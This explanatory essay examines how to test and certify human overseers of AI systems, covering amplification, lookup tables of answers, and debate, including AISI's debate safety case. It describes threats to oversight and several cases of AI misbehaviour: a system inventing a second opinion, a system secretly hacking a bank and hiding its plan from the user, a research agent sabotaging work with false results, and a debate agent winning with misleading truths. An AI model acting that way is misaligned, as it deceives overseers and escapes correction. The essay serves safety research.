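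The case shows that an AI system can invent a second opinion without being told to deceive anyone. Demir could check that opinion by running the code. A low-bandwidth overseer who reads "A second reviewer found no problem" cannot check it that way, so the developer would have to verify such messages before they reach the overseer, or keep them off the list.

### Tests that change the person

If a query corrupts an overseer, the developer has harmed someone and can't restore them to how they were before the test. If this happens at query 5,000 of 240,000 and nobody notices, 98 per cent of the test results describe the corrupted overseer rather than the one the developer set out to certify.

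Explaining the deception afterwards may not undo its effects. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after being told that the scores were meaningless, people who had received high scores rated their ability more highly than people who had received low ones. A fuller explanation, which included how false impressions survive such corrections, generally removed the effect. This is encouraging for mild deceptions, but nobody knows whether it would work on an argument strong enough to make a loyal employee change sides.

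Even harmless tests can change the people who take them. In the hospital study, people who completed several training sessions on fixed web pages had 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking on a later fake email for each session completed. Ho and colleagues can't be sure that the training caused this, since only people who keep failing can complete several sessions. However, interactive training didn't show the same pattern, which suggests that the content may have played a part. An overseer who has answered 240,000 test queries may similarly have become more bored, suspicious or skilled since the start.

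A developer can test the most dangerous-looking queries last, so that a successful attack spoils fewer of the other results. The developer can then remove the query used in the attack from the list, but still has to decide whether the overseer can continue. Replacing the overseer means starting again with someone who has no test record. If the overseer stays, the certificate covers a person who is known to have been vulnerable and has since had some kind of treatment.

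Consent is also difficult. The hospital's employees knew the programme existed but not when the emails would arrive, and the hospital assured them that failures would not affect their jobs. An overseer could agree to similar tests for ordinary mistakes, but it is harder to see how they could give informed consent to a search for whatever would change their loyalties, because neither they nor the tester knows what a successful search would do to them.

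### Compromise that leaves no sign

In phishing tests, software records every click on a fake link, so the tester knows when an attack has worked. It is harder to tell when an overseer has changed sides, because the overseer has a reason to hide it.

Interviews would add little evidence about whether an overseer is compromised. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths, usually with no special aids or training. Participants classified 47 per cent of lies as lies and 61 per cent of truths as truths. Suppose a tester of average ability initially thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the overseer is compromised. If the overseer seems honest in an interview, that chance falls to about 0.87 in 1,000. If the overseer seems dishonest, it rises only to 1.2 in 1,000.

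Professional vetting has failed too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and the authorities did not arrest him until 1994.

In some cases there would be no lie to detect. If a bad philosophical argument has convinced an overseer that sabotage is right, they may talk about their work calmly and consistently. An overseer tricked by an attacker into approving a dangerous plan may be just as confident that they made the right decision.

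Test queries with known answers are more useful here if the overseer can't distinguish them from real ones. Suppose a corrupted overseer gives wrong answers only about plans from one supplier, which make up one query in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 test queries that resemble the real mixture have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such plan, and take only 25 hours to answer. But a corrupted overseer who saves their one wrong answer for a question that nobody else can settle would pass all 3,000 tests.

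### Threats outside the query

A bounded list of inputs controls what appears on the overseer's screen, but an attacker can also phone the overseer at home. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat human oversight as a computer system and examine how someone might attack it. They start from four requirements for effective oversight: overseers must understand the AI system, be able to intervene in it, control their own actions, and have the right intentions.

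Testing someone on allowed queries gives little or no protection against several of the threats they identify:

| Threat | Why good answers to test queries don't help |
| --- | --- |
| An attacker or an AI agent uses the overseer's login | The person who passed the tests never sees the query |
| Someone pays the overseer to approve a plan | The overseer knows the right answer and gives a different one |
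| Someone threatens the overseer or their family | The pressure may begin after the tests have finished |
| An attacker alters information before it reaches the screen | The overseer judges a false description correctly |
| An attacker floods the network with traffic | The overseer can't see the problem or stop the system |
| The AI system gains enough control to override commands | The overseer gives the right command, but it has no effect |

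Ditz and colleagues also discuss conditions that can weaken oversight without an attacker. Tiredness can impair an overseer's control over their actions, and poor working conditions can reduce their motivation and attention. Time pressure, unclear responsibilities and interface design also matter. A developer can include some of these conditions in a test, but the results then apply only to that screen layout and workload. If a manager later doubles the number of queries per hour, the overseer will be working under untested conditions, even though the list is the same.

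Ditz and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of these threats is, and present their list as a starting point. Many of the remedies, such as encryption and monitoring for intruders, are familiar from computer security. For bribery and coercion, they suggest rules on conflicts of interest and safe ways to report threats. They also recommend training with simulated phishing campaigns, although such training made little difference in the San Diego trial.

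## From one tested overseer to a useful system

Repeated testing is necessary because people change between tests. A developer who has tested an overseer on every allowed query could avoid this problem by replacing the person with a lookup table of recorded answers, which Saunders describes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A table of 10⁸ answers, each about 100 characters long, would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

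### What a table of answers fixes

A table doesn't get tired, and nobody can bribe or threaten it, so its thousandth answer to a query will be the same as its first. It doesn't store earlier queries, so an attacker can't change its answers by putting harmless queries in a particular order, as the adversary did in the shape game. Experts can also review the answers at any time without putting more pressure on the person who gave them.

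However, the table would repeat every mistake recorded in it, whereas fingerprint examiners repeated only 30 per cent of their wrong exclusions when retested. The developer could record several answers to each query and keep the most common, which would remove most careless slips. This wouldn't help against an attack, because an attack misleads the person reliably. And if a query corrupts the overseer halfway through the recording, the second half of the answers will come from a corrupted person.

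A thief who copied the table could search it for mistakes without a stand-in for the overseer. Some answers would also go out of date, such as the answer to "Is this treaty still in force?"

Saunders uses the table mainly to judge whether the whole approach could be useful. He argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of a fixed table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

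### Preparing the answers in advance

People can spend years preparing an overseer who may have only seconds to answer a query. In the discussion under Dai (2018), *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggests training overseers in AI safety and giving them a manual on how breaking questions into small pieces can go wrong. Red teams would then look for queries that still cause mistakes. He expects this preparation to be safe because people would do it under normal conditions.

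Saunders later described two versions of the idea. In one, a research team writes down 100 million queries that it claims capture all human reasoning. For each query, the team adds sub-questions and a short program that combines the answers. In the other, the table of queries is too large to write out, so the team writes a manual and a hired worker follows it. He compares the worker to a trained translator, who can translate any ten-word English sentence into German on request even though nobody could list all the translations.

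An hour of expert review for each of 10⁸ answers would take 50,000 working years and cost $5 billion at $50 an hour. The developer could more realistically spend a full day on each of the 10,000 most dangerous-looking entries, which would take 40 working years. A manual avoids most of this expense, but the developer then has to trust the worker on queries nobody has tried.

One commenter objected that the researchers would have to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning before building the system. Christiano's approach had appealed to some people because it seemed to avoid that. Saunders partly agreed. He wrote that a worker could still notice a typing error in a question and answer it correctly, but that small inputs leave little room for such corrections. Software could add misspelled questions to the table, but a question with 30 letters has 750 versions with one wrong letter,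 so covering them all would make the table 751 times as long.

### "Human transistors"

Dai asked why the developer would still need people. If overseers see only tiny inputs, they can't use their natural feel for language or what other people want. He suggested they would become "human transistors", each doing a small mechanical job without understanding the whole calculation. If researchers could write instructions good enough for this to work, they could presumably write a computer program instead.

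Christiano's main reason to continue with amplification was that researchers might find a program that works but is far too slow to use. They could then make it fast enough to compete with other AI systems by training a model to produce its final answers in one step. His second reason was that people can express much more than hand-written code can, even when they see very little at a time.

Dai replied that the first reason doesn't require a human overseer, since the slow program could take the person's place, and that another method of speeding up the program might work just as well. Christiano agreed that another method would be fine, although he didn't know of one that could compete. He put the chance of this scenario at about 50 per cent, assuming that his approach works at all. By his estimate, a successful system might well have no human overseer to certify, and the developer would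 have to check a program instead.

Saunders defended the second reason, arguing that instructions in ordinary language are much easier to write than a formal program, though harder to verify. For example, a worker can consider what a word might mean in a sentence without anyone first writing a dictionary. Dai was unconvinced because dictionaries already exist. He asked for a better example of an instruction that a person could follow on small inputs but a programmer couldn't easily turn into code.

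### What people lose when they see only pieces

Translation shows why splitting a task can make the result worse. A bilingual person can translate a sentence using knowledge of the two languages that they can't fully explain, but they need to read the whole sentence to use it. Christiano accepts that a system built from people who see only fragments may eventually know no French and have to rely on advice such as "Consult an English-to-French dictionary."

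He nevertheless thinks that such a system could translate by working out meanings. Dai gave him an ambiguous 20-word sentence about undisciplined children, and Christiano sketched a method:

1. One copy of the overseer considers every way to cut the sentence in two. A 20-word sentence has 19 possible cuts.
2. Other copies list the likely meanings of each half, which they find by cutting the halves up in the same way.
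3. More copies combine the meanings in pairs and judge how plausible each combination is.

If the system never reuses an answer, this requires about 1.2 billion questions about phrases. The sentence contains only 210 different stretches of words, so storing the answers would avoid nearly all of those questions. Christiano described the full procedure as exponentially slow and doubted that it would find the second meaning Dai had in mind without a much wider search, for example through a large database of other texts.

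Dai worried more about understanding and helpfulness. To help someone while keeping them in control, he tries to work out what they mean and weighs their values against the request. Much of this depends on knowledge he can't put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments of a request may take it too literally and miss that it is ambiguous. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system secretly hacks into a bank without recognizing that this is against the user's morals.

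Christiano classed this as a lack of competence, and he expected a capable system to avoid it. The system would be working against the user if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Dai conceded that he had misunderstood Christiano's definition of a cooperative system. Christiano called Dai's essay a reasonable but not decisive objection.

A tester might establish that no allowed query turns the overseer against the user, and the finished system could still hack the bank because none of its overseers understood the request. Saunders thought that overseers with more information could be competent but might stop being cooperative, while overseers with very little might stay cooperative but be incompetent. He was unsure whether any amount in between would make them both competent and cooperative.

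Christiano hopes to solve the problem with a "universal core", a set of simple queries from which large enough groups could build arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. The core has to remain cooperative as the group grows, and the group has to become more skilled, but he doesn't expect the core to be good at understanding people at first. He argues that if human reasoning is universal at all, the set of all questions a person could put into words must contain such a core. The hard part is finding a small core. Nobody in the discussion produced one, and Christiano thinks doing so requires a better understanding of intelligence.

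Hubinger was more pessimistic and doubted that low-bandwidth overseers could be competitive, though this was a personal opinion with no experiment to support it. He preferred to filter out strange inputs and let the overseer see more of the ordinary ones. Dai asked whether Christiano agreed, recalling that Christiano had been undecided between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight when he last discussed it.

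### A judge who sees six pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tested how well a judge can do with very little information. In a debate, two AI agents argue for their answers and a judge chooses the winner. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

In the experiment, both agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge did not. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them. The judge was an image classifier trained on random selections of pixels, so the results don't show how a person would perform.

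| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest agent's win rate if the lie can change | Honest agent's win rate if both agents commit to a digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column makes debate look better than a direct comparison would, because the judge chose between two digits in that version of the debate but among ten with random pixels. The researchers partly offset this advantage by trying all nine possible lies and counting a win for the liar if any of them worked. When the lie could change, the judge again chose among all ten digits, and letting the agents choose the pixels improved its accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six.

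Even in the most favourable version, the liar won 11.1 per cent of the six-pixel games by showing only true pixels. The successful lies were mostly about eights and nines. Irving and colleagues think this happened because agents could reveal only pixels that weren't black. An honest agent could have disproved a claim that the digit was an eight by showing a black pixel where an eight would have a white line. A developer who shortens an overseer's list of inputs could also exclude the evidence that would expose a lie.

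The judge's input set is also enormous. The picture has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and each revealed pixel can have 255 shades. There are 3.2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six positions and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ ways to shade them. Multiplying these gives about 9 × 10²⁸ possible inputs.

| What the judge sees | Possible inputs | Time for one person at 30 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel with its position and shade | 200,000 | 10 working months |
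| Three positions without shades | 80 million | 333 working years |
| Two pixels with positions and shades | 20 billion | 83,000 working years |
| Four pixels with positions and shades | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ working years |
| Six pixels with positions and shades | 8.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 × 10²³ working years |

Saunders's six pixels produced only 17 million inputs because their positions were fixed and each had 16 shades. A human judge in this game would also need to know which two digits the agents were claiming. There are 45 possible pairs, which would raise the game's total to 3.9 × 10³⁰ inputs, more than the number at which Christiano feels unsafe.

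Most of these combinations never occur in real handwriting, but a single picture with 100 non-black pixels still offers 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a judge can be useful while seeing very little, but there were still far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Showing the judge three pixel positions without their shades would fit within 10⁸ inputs, but the researchers did not test a judge who saw fewer than four pixels.

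### Failure over many calls

A useful system would have to consult its overseers many times. Christiano's example is a question with 16 sub-questions. If each sub-question also has 16, five rounds of splitting produce about 1.1 million calls in total. Passing 10⁸ random tests without a failure puts the failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a million calls have at most a 3 per cent chance of including a failure.

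| Rounds of splitting | Total calls | Limit on the chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4,369 | 0.013% |
| 4 | 69,905 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.1 million | 3.4% |
| 6 | 17.9 million | 54% |
| 7 | 286 million | No useful limit |

These limits hold even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. But they hold only if every call comes from the tested distribution. An attacker who applies five bits of selection pressure to each call can make a given query up to 32 times as likely. For a million calls, this raises the limit from 3 to 96 per cent.

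Repeating a query doesn't help, because copies of one lookup table will give the same wrong answer. A majority vote among tables from three different people would help only if the tables rarely failed on the same queries. If each person had passed 10⁸ tests without a failure, the developer would have no failures to compare and couldn't tell how often the three fail together.

One wrong answer doesn't necessarily ruin the final result, since it may concern a minor point or be contradicted by another branch. Finding the error is harder, because no single overseer sees the whole problem. Dai pointed out that a programmer can look at a translation program's intermediate results and notice when one sounds wrong, but someone who sees only fragments can't. Saunders suggested working backwards from a known correct answer, asking at each step which sub-answer would need to change. This might work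 for a sentence that a customer has corrected, but not when the correct answer is unknown.

### Safe answers that add up to harm

A group can also do harm when none of its members has made a mistake. Christiano gives two examples.

In the first, ideas or habits spread through a group because the group keeps selecting whatever seems to work. Over time, this selection could produce a pattern that is good at spreading and at pursuing its own goals. Each member might pass along something that looks useful without noticing how the pattern is affecting the group. Christiano thinks the methods for making individuals more reliable and secure could also work on groups, but he says researchers lack the tools to analyse the problem.

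In the second example, a group asks two questions that look harmless. It first asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description is bound to be incomplete. If the group pursues it single-mindedly, the best plan may include hiding the plan from the user, who might otherwise change it.

If a tester showed an overseer the second question with a list of values, the overseer could answer correctly, a table could store the answer, and an expert could approve it. Christiano thinks the mistake is asking the question at all. He would have the group ask what it should do, given that these values are only its best guess about what the user wants. This wording allows the group to gather more information and let the user object. He was not sure that a group could be this careful at every step.

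Testers therefore need to judge the questions an overseer writes as well as the answers. They can do this one query at a time for mistakes they already recognise, such as Christiano's second question. But combinations of questions that nobody has yet identified as dangerous would pass the test. To find those, the developer would have to study whole groups of overseers at work, and there are far more possible combinations than single queries.

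### Safety arguments that allow for mistaken judges

Recent work on debate instead tries to make the system safe even if its judges sometimes make mistakes. Much of this work comes from UK AISI, where Geoffrey Irving now works. Its researchers write safety cases, which *Safety cases at AISI* defines as structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context.

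Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, so that another AI system can point out flaws that a human judge would miss. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
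2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The agent works in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

Together, the second and fourth claims remove the need to certify every input. If colleagues repeat important experiments before relying on them, an occasional false result does limited damage. The argument would not suit an agent whose first wrong answer could cause a disaster. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) counts the sketch among the early research in a growing field. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a guide to the research still needed, not as proof that an existing system is safe.

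Occasional errors by a judge are easier to tolerate than systematic ones, because agents can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge always makes. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018. If one agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind, since people tend to evaluate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion.

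One response appeared in the 2025 discussion of UK AISI's alignment research. It assumes that people answer some small share of queries, ε, incorrectly, but doesn't assume that anyone knows which ones. The debate then includes a check on whether errors in that share could reverse the final answer. If they could, the system reports that it is uncertain.

As a simplified example, suppose a judge may be wrong about one query in 1,000, and a conclusion depends on 1,000 separate answers. If the majority decides, and 700 answers support the conclusion while 300 oppose it, one error makes no difference and the system can report the result. But if the conclusion is a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, a single error could make it wrong, so the system has to report that it is uncertain.

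Long chains are common in proofs and plans, so a cautious system might say "uncertain" too often to be useful. Irving and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in their original design. They wanted judges to reward agents for admitting ignorance, but only if the agents could justify it, because debate would be worthless if agents could always win by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

The proposal needs a limit, ε, on how often the judge is wrong, which random tests can provide. For example, 30,000 tests without an error would support an ε of one in 10,000, if the testers drew their queries from the distribution that the debate assumes. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that it still makes a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming they are always right.

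In its research agenda, UK AISI treats mathematical guarantees about debate as only one part of a safety case. It plans to combine them with tests of the AI model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. It also funds or carries out cognitive science research, partly to check the assumptions about the people who provide the judgements.

A small error rate can describe a judge who misunderstands some queries, but not one whom a query has permanently turned against the task. A lookup table of a person's recorded answers, or a model that imitates the person and starts afresh for each query, would limit the damage to one answer, provided that the person was still honest when recorded or imitated.
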